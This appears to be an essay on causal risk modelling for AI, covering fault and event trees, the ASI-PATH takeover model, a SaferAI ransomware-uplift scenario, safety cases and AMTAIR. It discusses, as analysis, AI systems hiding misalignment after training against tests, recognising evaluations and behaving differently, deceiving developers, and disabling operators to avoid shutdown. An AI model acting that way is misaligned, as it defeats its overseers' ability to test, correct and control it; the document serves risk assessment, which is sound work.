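Engineers build a fault tree by starting with the accident and working backwards. Below the accident they put the events that could cause it, joined by gates. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means one is enough. If the events are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of their probabilities, and at an OR gate it is one minus the probability that none happens. The engineers continue downwards until they reach failures whose rates they can estimate, such as a valve sticking. They can then use the tree to find the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the accident.

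An event tree runs forwards from a single event, such as a nuclear power station losing its electricity supply, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. Each path ends in an outcome, such as a safe shutdown or a damaged core, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of both methods was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

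### ASI-PATH

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies these methods to AI takeover. Its model, ASI-PATH, covers one kind of scenario. People build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, and it develops into an artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is far more intelligent than humans in all respects. The ASI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

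The catastrophe is at the top of a fault tree. Just below it are two conditions joined by AND, namely that an ASI gains the advantage and that its actions are unsafe. Each of these needs three more conditions. For an ASI to gain the advantage:

- superintelligence through self-improvement must be possible,
- someone must create a seed AI, and
- containment must fail.

For its actions to be unsafe:

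- human attempts to make its goals safe must fail,
- the AI must not make its own goals safe, and
- nothing must deter it from acting unsafely.

All six are necessary, so removing any one would prevent this kind of catastrophe. Not all of them can be removed, since nobody can change whether superintelligence is possible.

Lower layers break the conditions down further. There are several routes to a seed AI, and any one of them would be enough. One is to copy a human brain into software, which requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the result. Blocking any of those three stages would close that route but leave the other routes open.

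The influence diagram adds five interventions as decision nodes, with arrows to the events they might affect. Review boards for AI research have a separate arrow to each type of seed AI. Barrett and Baum suggest that a board might restrain a large project modelled on the brain more easily than an AI that emerged from existing networks such as the internet. Enhancing human abilities has arrows only to the slow kinds of takeoff, because even enhanced humans could not keep up with a fast one. Funding for safety research has thirty arrows, one for each combination of three approaches to making goals safe, five ways each approach could fail, and two periods, before and during takeoff.

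The model uses only true and false, not numbers, so it shows where a safeguard would act but not which safeguard would help most. Barrett and Baum left the numbers for later work because many of the quantities are so uncertain, and in one place even the logic was uncertain. Developers could build safety measures into a seed AI before takeoff or guide it during takeoff, but nobody knew whether one of these would be enough, so the model has a gate labelled "AND/OR?". With AND, goal safety fails only if both kinds of measure fail, while with OR, it fails if either does. Suppose the measures before takeoff fail with probability 0.5 and those during takeoff with probability 0.6, independently. The AND gate then gives a failure probability of 0.3 and the OR gate gives 0.8. An analyst who thinks the two gates equally likely would use 0.55, but finding out which gate is right would be more useful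 than a better estimate of how likely either kind of measure is to fail.

### A ransomware attack, step by step

Murray and his co-authors, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, added numbers for a more familiar kind of harm. They define risk as how often a sequence of events begins, multiplied by the probability that it runs to the end and by the harm it causes if it does. They choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cybercrime this gave 560 combinations, too many to model, so they kept those that were realistic, had happened often enough to leave some data, and seemed likely to change with AI.

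The method starts with an estimate of each scenario's risk without AI. Experts then say how each number in the estimate would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve test problems up to a given difficulty. A Bayesian network containing pieces of fault and event trees combines their answers. The method uses a network because trees alone deal badly with shared causes, such as an attacker's skill, which affects many steps at once.

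Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. One concerns criminal groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized businesses through unpatched software. They copy the victim's data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. These are the most likely values without AI, with the number of attacks that survive each step:

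| Step | Estimate | Attacks left per year |
|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 (range 1 to 40) | |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (range 75 to 500) | 2,000 |
| Get into the network | 60% | 1,200 |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 600 |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 420 |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 273 |
| Encrypt the data and disrupt the business | 80% | 218 |
| Victim pays | 30% | 66 |

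The table leaves out some steps, such as copying the data, so its totals are upper limits. Murray and his co-authors put the overall rate of technical success at about 10%, which means about 200 successful attacks and 60 payments a year. At the scenario's typical ransom of $100,000, the groups would collect about $6 million a year. The full model also includes what victims spend on recovery. It draws many values at random from each expert's range instead of just multiplying the most likely values, because a long upper tail can raise the average substantially.

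This breakdown shows how much AI could add at each step. Perfecting a step that now succeeds half the time would double the number of successful attacks. Perfecting the encryption step, which already succeeds 80% of the time, would increase the number by only a quarter. Making all five technical steps certain to succeed could multiply successful attacks by at most about nine, unless AI also increased the number of groups or attempts.

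A defender can halve the total risk by halving the success rate of any one step. The best place to start is therefore the step whose success rate is easiest to halve, provided AI will not soon undo the work. In the ransomware scenario, the language models that the team used as simulated experts estimated that AI would give attackers little help in spreading between machines. The rationale they produced was that even clever software cannot enter a properly isolated part of a network. If this is right, isolating parts of a network would remain useful as AI improves.

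The figure of ten groups comes from its own series of estimates. The team estimated that about 700 affiliates, meaning criminals who rent ransomware from larger operators, were active. It assumed that 200 of them were groups of the right size, that 40% of those attacked businesses of the right size, that 40% of those both copied and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. Some of these fractions come from industry surveys and others are guesses, so the estimate ranges from 1 to 40 groups.

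The estimate of how many attacks a group attempts each year is inconsistent about what counts as an affiliate. The team considered three figures: about 150 attempts based on a group's working hours, 350 based on records of successful attacks, and 400 for a group that wanted one payment a month. The records show roughly three to six successes a year, and most count them per affiliate. The team treated an affiliate as one person and multiplied by ten for a group of ten, but when it counted groups, it treated a whole group as one affiliate. If an affiliate is a whole group, a 10% success rate would mean 30 to 60 attempts a year per group, which is below even the low estimate of 75. Victims often keep attacks quiet, so the true number may be higher. Still, readers can find the discrepancy in the calculation only because each box in the model is the rate of an event that someone can count.

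With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further on the assumption that AI could solve every problem in the two tests used, Cybench and BountyBench. The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

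### Thresholds and bands

Jackson, Raman and four co-authors proposed another approach in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). As Jackson and colleagues summarise it in their report on open problems, the model is a Bayesian network of the conditions that together determine whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold that matters to regulators. It does not follow one attack from start to finish. Defences and attackers' capabilities are both nodes, so the network can represent the balance between them. Its output is a probability that could trigger a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit.

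This network can include more context than a single attack path can, but it needs many more numbers from experts. A full Bayesian network would have posed the same difficulty for MTAIR. The scenario method keeps its questions simple by leaving things out. For example, it describes defences only as they were at the start and does not model how defenders would respond to AI.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, are more worried about missing a danger altogether. Their framework begins with a list of aspects of an AI system, including what it can do, what it knows and what it has access to. Assessors check the list for hazards, then trace a pathway from each hazard to harm in society. They work forward from a capability to what it could lead to, and backward from a harm to what it would have required. They also consider how society might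 amplify the harm, for instance if someone deliberately exploits a flaw.

Their estimates are bands about an order of magnitude wide, because they think point probabilities need the kind of historical data that insurers have. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) likewise allows for cases where precise numbers are not feasible, and gives the UK's National Risk Register as an example. The register compares threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. Bands show uncertainty, but they can hide the effect of a safeguard, because one that cuts a risk by two thirds may leave it in the same band.

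The 22 experts at a workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues in 2026 reached no consensus on which type of model suits which AI risk. The report lists fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks, influence diagrams and chain event graphs. Two groups that model the same danger with different diagrams will struggle to compare their results. Even so, the participants were inclined to accept several models. A regulator asking whether a system has crossed a threshold needs a model that is clear near the threshold, while someone choosing between safeguards needs one that gets the causal pathways right.

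### Mechanisms nobody has seen

Ransomware suits causal graphs well because criminals have carried out thousands of attacks and investigators have described the steps. Loss of control over an advanced AI has no such history. Murray and colleagues believe their method would extend to it, but they acknowledge that there is no ordinary baseline for measuring what AI adds. There is also no equivalent of MITRE's catalogue to supply the steps.

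The steps may also be the wrong thing to look for. A fault tree works for a power station because engineers know its parts and how each can fail. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network does not divide into parts like this, and that an AI system might discover ways to fail that nobody has diagrammed. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. ASI-PATH keeps its logic complete by including boxes for "other" types of seed AI and "other" failures. But a box for unknown mechanisms doesn't identify anything a policymaker could act on, and any number in it is a credence, like those in graphs of belief.

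In *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?*, Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a formal model must contain to help evaluate arguments that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether this hypothesis is true. If an argument depends on some feature of the world, a model without that feature cannot test the argument. For example, to test the argument that an AI would disable its operators because they might switch it off, a model must include operators who can switch the AI off and an AI that can act to prevent it. They identify several such necessary conditions, each of which seems to make the model considerably more complex. They conclude that the dynamics of extinction may be beyond the reach of current scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real.

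By this standard, ASI-PATH organises the arguments about takeover but does not test them. One of its boxes represents the outcome in which humans fail to make an AI's goals safe. The dispute is about the process that would lead to that outcome, so assigning the box a probability would not advance it.

The best argument for causal models is that they can be useful even when incomplete. Someone who doubts every estimate about an AI's goals can still study containment, because a model of how systems escape from test environments does not need a theory of their goals. Workshop participants noted that many current models cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios and may therefore give lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous, though not that it is safe, and it may be enough for choosing which known pathway to close first.

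### Racing and other loops

A Bayesian network cannot contain a cycle, but some of the causes people worry about most form feedback loops. If one company cuts its safety testing to release a system sooner, its rival may do the same, which puts pressure on the first company to cut further. Attackers and defenders respond to each other in the same way.

Modellers can avoid the cycle by giving each variable a separate node for each period, so that one company's choice this year affects its rival's choice next year. The result is a time-sliced network. Suppose that each of two companies has a 20% chance of cutting its testing in the first year. In every later year, a company cuts its testing with probability 0.7 if its rival did so the year before, and 0.2 if not. If p is the probability for one year, the probability for the next is

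0.7 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p)

This gives 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.375 in the first four years, and the figure approaches 0.40. A model covering only the first year would leave out half of the eventual problem.

The loop also affects which policy looks best. If a regulator forces both companies to test fully in the first year and then leaves them alone, the probabilities in the next two years are 0.20 and 0.30, so the order delays the race by one year. If an agreement makes each company less likely to copy its rival, reducing that probability from 0.7 to 0.45, the long-run probability falls from 0.40 to about 0.27. A graph of belief might show that racing makes a catastrophe more credible, but it could not show the difference between these policies.

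Jackson and colleagues agree that nodes for separate periods and explicit responses by defenders are technically feasible, but they worry that these additions require many more estimates and add uncertainty. The example needs few numbers because it assumes that companies react the same way every year, which is doubtful in an industry that changes this fast. Murray and colleagues kept their model static because it covers a single year and data are scarce. Another option is to keep the graph simple and redraw it often, though workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

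### Whose causes?

In AI risk analysis, the decision to draw a causal arrow usually rests on expert opinion, and drawing the arrow from cause to effect does not make that opinion any better. For example, Barrett and Baum write in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail "or" if the containment of the superintelligence fails. In the next sentence they restate this as a takeoff happening "and" the resulting superintelligence not being contained. If each barrier has an independent 50% chance of failing, the first version gives a 75% chance of failure and the second gives 25%. Experience with AI development so far could not show which version is right, though the second is closer to how people usually think about two barriers in a row.

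The numbers are opinions too. For the ransomware scenario, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI's team approached gave estimates, discussed them and then revised them. One estimate was three times lower than the baseline it was supposed to build on, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts. When the team compared the two methods on ransomware, the human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the risk were much higher than the model's, in some cases over ten times as high.

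The team tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. It falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and sent all twelve to one of its experts, who objected to all three false ones. This is mildly reassuring about the numbers, but the test involved only one person, in a field with plenty of data, and did not check whether the arrows are right.

Incident data could do that in principle, and Murray and colleagues make at least one prediction that such data could refute. Once AI can solve all of BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws, they expect each criminal group to carry out many more attacks that both copy and encrypt data, an increase they think security firms should be able to see. But if these attacks do increase, it will be hard to tell why. AI systems improve month by month while criminals and defenders change their habits, and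 the usual databases of software flaws do not record whether an attacker used AI. As AI becomes an ordinary part of hacking, there will also be fewer attacks without AI for comparison.

Randomised trials avoid this problem. In an uplift study, researchers give some people, but not others, access to an AI system and compare how well the two groups do at a task such as breaking into a test network. Because the researchers decide who gets the AI, a difference between the groups is evidence that the AI caused it. Such an experiment can distinguish a causal graph from another graph with the same probabilities. Jackson and colleagues propose using these studies to check parts of a risk model when nobody can check the whole. SaferAI's team hopes to publish its predictions before the results are known.

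Nobody can run a trial on a state's intelligence service attacking its real targets, and AI may help novices in a hacking exercise in different ways than it helps professional criminals. For loss of control, researchers can test whether a containment method works on today's systems, but not whether it would work on a superintelligence. So experiments can support the arrows near the start of a path to catastrophe, but those near the end will probably continue to depend on argument.

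## The case for keeping both kinds of arrow apart

When experiments can't settle whether a causal arrow is right, an analyst has to argue for it, and drawing that argument takes a second kind of arrow, which runs from evidence to the conclusion it supports. For instance, tests that missed problems in earlier AI systems are a reason to expect tests to miss problems again, but those earlier misses are not a step on the causal path to a catastrophe. The third position on risk graphs is that an analysis needs both kinds of arrow and the analyst has to label them.

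MTAIR mixes causal arrows and support arrows without labeling them. Following a sound causal arrow and then a sound support arrow can lead to a false inference, so the missing labels can matter even to someone who only wants credences and has no policy in mind.

### The sprinkler and the rain

Pearl (1988), in *Embracing Causality in Default Reasoning*, identified this problem in programs that use default rules, which normally hold but allow exceptions. Suppose a program has two rules: if the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet, and if the grass is wet, it rained. Each rule is reasonable, but a program that applies one after the other will conclude from the sprinkler being on that it rained.

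The first rule is causal because it goes from a cause to its expected effect, and the second is evidential because it goes from an effect to its usual explanation. Pearl's solution is to record how the program arrived at each belief. A belief based on evidence can trigger either kind of rule, but a belief that is only a prediction can trigger only causal rules. The conference version of the paper, Pearl's *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning* (1987), applies this to wet grass as follows.

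| Why the program believes the grass is wet | Next rule | Conclusion | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grass is cold and shiny (evidence) | Evidential | It rained | Yes |
| The grass is cold and shiny (evidence) | Causal | My shoes are wet | Yes |
| The sprinkler was on (prediction) | Causal | My shoes are wet | Yes |
| The sprinkler was on (prediction) | Evidential | It rained | No |

One alternative is to write the exceptions into the rule, so that wet grass means rain unless the sprinkler was on. Pearl objects that the list of exceptions would be unmanageably long and would also block good inferences. His example is the rule that a child who can read is probably over seven. If Joe's father is a professor of English, one might expect Joe to read, but this is no reason to think he is over seven. If a test then shows that Joe reads well, it becomes reasonable again to infer that he is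 over seven, but an exception for professors' children would still block that inference.

The labels don't show how much one explanation should weaken another. If a car's starter motor has burned out, the car's failure to start is no longer a sign of a flat battery. A professor's influence on his son is weaker, so the reading test keeps most of its value as evidence. Pearl concluded that the distinction is fully effective only in a system that also represents degrees of belief, as a Bayesian network does.

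### Training and clean tests

The same mistake is easy to make about AI. In the example of the developer who tests a system before deployment, the analyst's credence in misalignment was 20%. A clean test lowered it to 10%, and warning signs raised it to 60%. Suppose the developer now trains the system not to show the bad behaviour that the test detects, and this raises the probability of a clean test from 80% to 93%. Someone who follows the arrows from training to clean tests, and from clean tests to alignment, might calculate

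0.93 × 0.10 + 0.07 × 0.60 = 0.135

On this reasoning, the training reduces the credence in misalignment from 20% to 13.5% before anyone has run the test. But the argument gives no reason to think that the training changed the system's goals. The training may only have removed the visible signs of misalignment. The figures of 10% and 60% no longer apply, because they were for a system without this training.

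The training might also make the system more aligned. That is a separate causal claim, which needs its own arrow from training to alignment and its own evidence.

### Turning arguments into networks

A Bayesian network whose arrows run from cause to effect avoids this error. Training and misalignment both affect the test result, which makes the result a collider, so learning only about the training leaves the credence in misalignment at 20%. But people also argue from effects to causes, so someone has to convert those arguments to fit the network.

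Laskey's *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (1990) proposed a system for doing this. It stores each argument in a form based on philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work, with places for the grounds, the claim, the strength of the link, the warrant that justifies the link, the backing for the warrant, and possible rebuttals. The argument can run from cause to effect or from effect to cause. The system tags each proposition as a cause or an effect, and the tags determine which way the network's arrows point.

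In Laskey's example, a robot finds its favourite necklace missing and suspects the maid. The argument goes from the missing necklace to the theft, but the arrow in the network goes the other way. The rebuttals are that the robot misplaced the necklace or that someone else took it. When a colleague vouches for the maid, the robot returns to the rebuttals, remembers that children were playing in the room, and adds the children to the network. A probability alone would not have preserved those alternatives. Similarly, if a forecaster gives a 10% probability to AI takeover by "other" mechanisms, nobody can later check which mechanisms the forecaster had considered without a record of them.

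Researchers on legal evidence have developed such methods furthest. Many of them start from Wigmore charts, which lawyers use to connect testimony with the questions before a court. According to *A comparison of graphical methods* (2024), such a chart includes questions like whether a witness is generally truthful and was in a position to know. Wieten, Bex and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Causality in Constructing Bayesian Network Graphs from Legal Arguments*, give a recipe for turning a labelled chart into a network:

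1. Give each claim one node, which it shares with its denial.
2. Keep the direction of every causal arrow.
3. Reverse every evidential arrow.
4. If an exception undermines an evidential inference, draw an arrow from the exception to the evidence. If it undermines a causal inference, draw the arrow to the effect.
5. Check the network for cycles and for independence assumptions that nobody intended.

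The recipe assumes that the chart follows Pearl's rule, so a causal arrow may not lead into an evidential one. The chart must therefore show the training in the AI example as an exception to the inference from clean tests to alignment.

| In the argument | Label | In the network |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluators' report supports the claim that the test was clean | Evidential | Test result → report |
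| A clean test supports the claim that the system is aligned | Evidential | Alignment → test result |
| Misalignment leads to a catastrophe | Causal | Alignment → catastrophe |
| Training against what the test detects undermines the inference from clean tests to alignment | Exception | Training → test result |

"Alignment" here is a single node whose two values are aligned and misaligned. The network still needs probabilities. Suppose that without the training, an aligned system passes the test with probability 0.90 and a misaligned one with probability 0.40, as in the original example. With the training, these become 0.95 and 0.85. If the analyst trusts the report completely, then

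P(misaligned | clean, training) = 0.2 × 0.85 / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.17 / 0.93 ≈ 0.18

The clean test lowers the credence from 20% to only 18%, compared with 10% for a system without the training. The credence in catastrophe falls from 6.8% to 6.3%, assuming the training has no other bearing on it. If the training made every system pass, aligned or not, a clean test would not change either figure.

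Wieten and colleagues also suggest a check on the numbers. Alignment and training are competing explanations of a clean test, so accepting one should make the other less likely. This requires that the probability of a clean test with both, times its probability with neither, be no greater than the product of its probabilities with each one alone. Here 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 is less than 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.77, so the numbers meet this condition.

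They tried the recipe on the case of Nicola Sacco, whom a US court convicted, with Bartolomeo Vanzetti, of killing a guard in a 1920 robbery. Two officers testified that Sacco had reached under his coat during his arrest, and the prosecution inferred that he was going for his gun because he knew he was guilty. The recipe gave almost the same network as one that Joseph Kadane and David Schum had built by hand.

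Wieten, Bex and colleagues returned to the case with a more precise method in *Information Graphs and Their Use for Bayesian Network Graph Construction* (2021), and found a larger difference. The defence maintained that Sacco carried the gun to shoot rabbits or for his work as a night watchman. The chart did not specify how these reasons conflicted with the prosecution's story. Wieten and colleagues treated them as rival explanations of why he would draw the gun, perhaps to surrender it, so they drew arrows from the innocent reasons to the intention to draw. Kadane and Schum had drawn arrows from the intention to use the gun on the officers to the innocent reasons. Both networks come from the same chart, and the direction of the arrows depended on how the modellers interpreted the unclear conflict.

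Modellers can avoid some of these choices by reusing standard pieces. In 2013, Norman Fenton, Martin Neil and David Lagnado published a set of these for legal cases, which they called "idioms". According to *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017), the aim was to avoid building each network ad hoc. *Explainable Automated Reasoning in Law using Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation* (2020) adds that Fenton and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, which tests whether small changes in someone's subjective probabilities would alter the result. The collider formed by alignment, training and test result could be an idiom for AI, since it occurs wherever a developer trains a system against the test that will be used to evaluate it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such parts could be shared between risk models, but point out that research groups would first have to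 agree on common definitions.

Other methods turn networks back into arguments. Sjoerd Timmer and colleagues developed the support graph, which extracts a network's patterns of reasoning so that people can read them as arguments. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) describes how to put each step into words, using "causes" for steps from parent to child and "is evidence that" for steps in the opposite direction. This would be an easy test for a risk graph. If the output includes the statement that a clean test causes a system to be aligned, someone has drawn an arrow backwards. Bex and Renooij, in *From Arguments to Constraints on a Bayesian Network*, offer a more formal check, which derives constraints from people's arguments and compares an existing network with them.

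### A risk model inside a safety case

Analysts can also separate the arrows by putting them in two different structures, as Jackson and colleagues propose for decisions about deploying AI systems. The lower layer is a causal risk model, which describes pathways to harm and estimates their probability and severity, for example by following the steps of a cyberattack. The upper layer is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It uses the risk model's results as evidence.

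In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) study a safety case template whose main claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it: that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. A risk model of ransomware could support the first claim but would be almost irrelevant to the second. The model's arrows from one attack step to the next are causal, and the arrow from its final estimate to the first claim is a support arrow.

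Keeping the safety case separate from the causal risk model makes it easier to see where a doubt belongs. A risk model cannot show that it includes every important pathway, so the argument for its completeness belongs in the safety case. A trial that measures how much AI helps attackers is evidence for one of the model's causal arrows and need not be a box in the model. Workshop participants worried that AI systems might recognise tests and behave differently in them. In the safety case, this worry is a rebuttal to the inference from good test results to safe behaviour in use. In a causal model, it would be an arrow from the system's recognition of the test to the test result.

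The arrangement makes it easy to count evidence twice. A benchmark result might lower an estimate in the risk model and then appear in the safety case as a further reason for confidence. To prevent this, reviewers would have to trace each piece of evidence through both layers.

### How confident is the argument?

A safety case can involve two different probabilities. One is the probability of harm, which may be part of the claim, and the other is confidence in the argument for that claim. Barrett and colleagues compare this with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine tomorrow and whose forecasts of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20. That 95% measures how reliable such forecasts are and is not part of the prediction itself.

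For rare disasters, confidence in the argument can matter far more than the probability in the claim. Suppose a safety case concludes that the yearly probability of a disaster is one in a million, and a reviewer is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the reviewer would put the probability at 1%. The overall probability is then

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

This is about 500 times the figure in the safety case. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so refining the causal model would make little difference unless it also made the argument more reliable.

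Engineers have tried to calculate such confidence from the parts of an argument. In 2011 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed using Bayesian networks for this. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed the proposed methods in 2017 and showed that they can give implausible results. They also pointed out that supporters usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of testing the methods in a controlled experiment.

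Barrett and colleagues applied two simple methods to a fragment of the cyber safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. The first multiplies the confidence in each part, and the second adds up the doubts. By either method, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each part:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

1 − 7 × 0.007 ≈ 0.95

With 95% confidence in each of the seven parts, multiplying the confidences gives only 70% overall, and subtracting the total doubt from 100% gives 65%. Multiplying assumes that the parts are independent. Subtracting gives a lower bound even if they are not, because it counts overlapping doubts more than once. Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% confidence in each part would be very hard to achieve for claims about the future, and a complete safety case would have many more than seven parts.

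The result would be better if several arguments supported the same claim. If two independent arguments each have 90% confidence, the chance that both fail is only 1%. But arguments about the same AI system often depend on the same tests, which makes them likely to fail together.

Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models play a panel of experts to estimate the confidence in each part. They argue that this makes the estimates easier to reproduce and potentially more transparent. Jackson and colleagues warn that such methods could be circular, because the models giving the estimates are the same kind of system as the one being assessed. More capable models might also give biased answers, or answers that serve some other aim.

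Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, but they think the attempt can improve a safety case. Among other benefits, it helps a developer decide which doubts to investigate first. Their method ranks doubts by how much each would reduce overall confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be justified, and how much work it would take to resolve. A developer can use this ranking even if nobody believes the overall confidence figure.

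### The cost of labels

People who draw argument maps usually don't say whether a link is causal or evidential, so a modeller may have to ask them. After the map is converted, someone still has to check the graph and obtain the probabilities, which usually means more work for experts. Wieten and colleagues can derive some constraints on the probabilities automatically, but not the probabilities themselves. For a large risk graph, the whole process would take a lot of work.

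Labelling the arrows without converting them takes much less work, because it requires only one decision per arrow. A team with little time could begin with the arrows connected to test results, where Pearl's error is a particular danger, and those connected to anything a policy might change.

Wieten and colleagues note that the computer scientist David Poole avoided the problem of mixed rules by building a reasoning framework that uses only causal arrows and reasons backwards along them. But readers may find such a graph harder to understand. In *Representing narrative and testimonial knowledge in sense-making software for crime analysis* (2008), van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues showed diagrams to 27 law students and PhD students with law degrees. When an arrow led from a witness's statement to the claim that a suspect had bought a weapon, 23 participants correctly interpreted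 it as evidence. When the arrow was reversed, only 15 correctly interpreted it as causal or explanatory.

Asking people to choose the labels also causes problems. When the participants had to choose between "explains" and "is evidence for", 25 of the 27 chose "is evidence for" for an eyewitness's statement about a stolen bicycle. Only 12 did so for a coroner's report that a victim had been hit in the head, apparently because they considered a coroner more reliable and used the label to express certainty. But a reliable report is still evidence, and it does not cause the injury it describes.

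Only 8 participants chose "explains" for the link from owning a gun to shooting someone. Owning a gun makes a shooting possible, but it does not explain why the owner fired. Risk graphs contain similar links, such as the link from an AI system being able to deceive its developers to the system deceiving them. Two analysts could agree on all the facts in this case and still label the link differently.

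Some disagreements about labels make no difference. The recipe draws the arrow from conscience to escape whether Sacco's guilty conscience makes him want to escape or his wish to escape is evidence of a guilty conscience. A disagreement about what causes what is more serious. If analysts cannot agree whether a warning shot would bring extinction closer or only reveal an existing danger, they should draw a graph for each possibility, because a single label would hide the dispute.

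Some links also fit neither label. Wieten and colleagues give definitions and bare statistical correlations as examples, and leave them for future work. They mention that Fenton and Neil's guidelines for building networks treat definitions separately, with arrows from the parts of a concept to the concept itself. A risk graph may need a definitional link of this kind if losing control is part of what its "existential catastrophe" box means. If that link were labelled causal, readers might look for a safeguard that could prevent the catastrophe after humans had lost control, but no such safeguard could exist.

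## What the arrows in published AI risk models stand for

Published AI risk models seldom label their arrows, so readers have to infer each arrow's meaning from the boxes it connects. Support arrows are fairly easy to recognise, because changing the evidence would not change whether the conclusion is true. Definitional arrows, which join claims linked by meaning or logic, are easier to mistake for causal ones because they also seem to lead from one event to another.

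### Telling causes from definitions

*Noncausal Connections* (1974), by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, discusses the death of Socrates, which made his wife Xanthippe a widow. Her widowhood depended on his death, but his death did not cause it in the way that hemlock caused his death. Nothing had to travel from the prison to her. Because she was married to him, her becoming a widow consisted in his dying.

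The philosopher of science James Woodward has proposed a condition, independent fixability, that rules out such cases. It must be logically and conceptually possible to set the variables in a causal model to any combination of their values. Fire and smoke meet this condition, because someone could light a fire and extract the smoke, or make smoke without a fire. Socrates's death and his wife's widowhood fail it, because if he dies while married, she is by definition a widow. Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock similarly advise against having separate variables for saying hello and saying hello loudly, since anyone who says it loudly has said it.

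The condition concerns meaning, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could set the variables in practice. Probabilities of exactly 1 and 0 don't determine whether an arrow is causal. A light switch might work every time and still be a cause of the light coming on, because someone could remove the bulb.

Some boxes hold claims about timeless facts, such as what the laws of physics allow. People's credence in these claims can change as they learn more, but nobody can make the claims true or false. An arrow out of such a box may help explain an event, but it doesn't give anyone a way to prevent it.

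### How AMTAIR finds its arrows

Meyer's master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), builds on MTAIR. It presents AMTAIR, a prototype that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. The chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* estimates that formalising one argument by hand took 200 to 400 hours of expert time, whereas AMTAIR takes minutes. The thesis includes the prompts and much of the code, so readers can compare the arrows with the instructions that produced them.

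The chapter *AMTAIR* describes two main steps. A language model first reads the text and lists its claims and the connections between them. The software then generates a question for every probability the network might need, and a language model answers these questions, using the author's own figures where there are any. Meyer separated the steps so that a person could check the structure before any numbers were added.

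For the structure, Meyer borrowed ArgDown, a notation for argument maps in which the reasons for and against a claim are indented beneath it and marked with plus and minus signs. AMTAIR keeps this layout, but Meyer writes in *Context and Theoretical Foundations* that "the hierarchy represents causal influence rather than logical support". An indented claim is therefore a cause of the claim it is indented under. The code that reads the notation treats plus and minus signs alike, so only the probabilities can show whether a cause makes its effect more or less likely.

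The prompt instructs the language model to extract the author's "implicit causal model" and to look for words such as "causes", "affects", "influences" and "depends on". "Depends on" covers much more than causation. For example, a conclusion depends on its premises, and Xanthippe's widowhood depended on her husband's death. The prompt provides no way to record such links except as causes.

One of the chapter's own examples shows the result. In this short passage, artificial general intelligence leads to an intelligence explosion, which leads to power-seeking, and "without solved alignment, such power-seeking behavior poses existential risks". AMTAIR turns this into a chain of four boxes, the last of which is "existential risk", described as a threat to humanity's existence. But if power-seeking AI systems threaten humanity, nothing further has to happen for that last box to be true. The chain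 omits the condition about alignment, which does concern a cause.

### Carlsmith's argument as a network

Meyer's main test was Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. *AMTAIR* reports a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows "encoding causal relationships", but the extracted structure printed in the thesis's appendix has 23 nodes and only 22 arrows.

| Arrows | Number | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness → APS systems | 3 | Definitional |
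| Power-seeking scales up → humans are disempowered | 1 | Definitional |
| Humans are disempowered → existential catastrophe | 1 | Definitional, though arguable |
| Instrumental convergence, problems with proxies and problems with search → alignment is difficult | 3 | Support, though arguable |
| Usefulness and competition → incentives to build APS systems | 2 | Causal |
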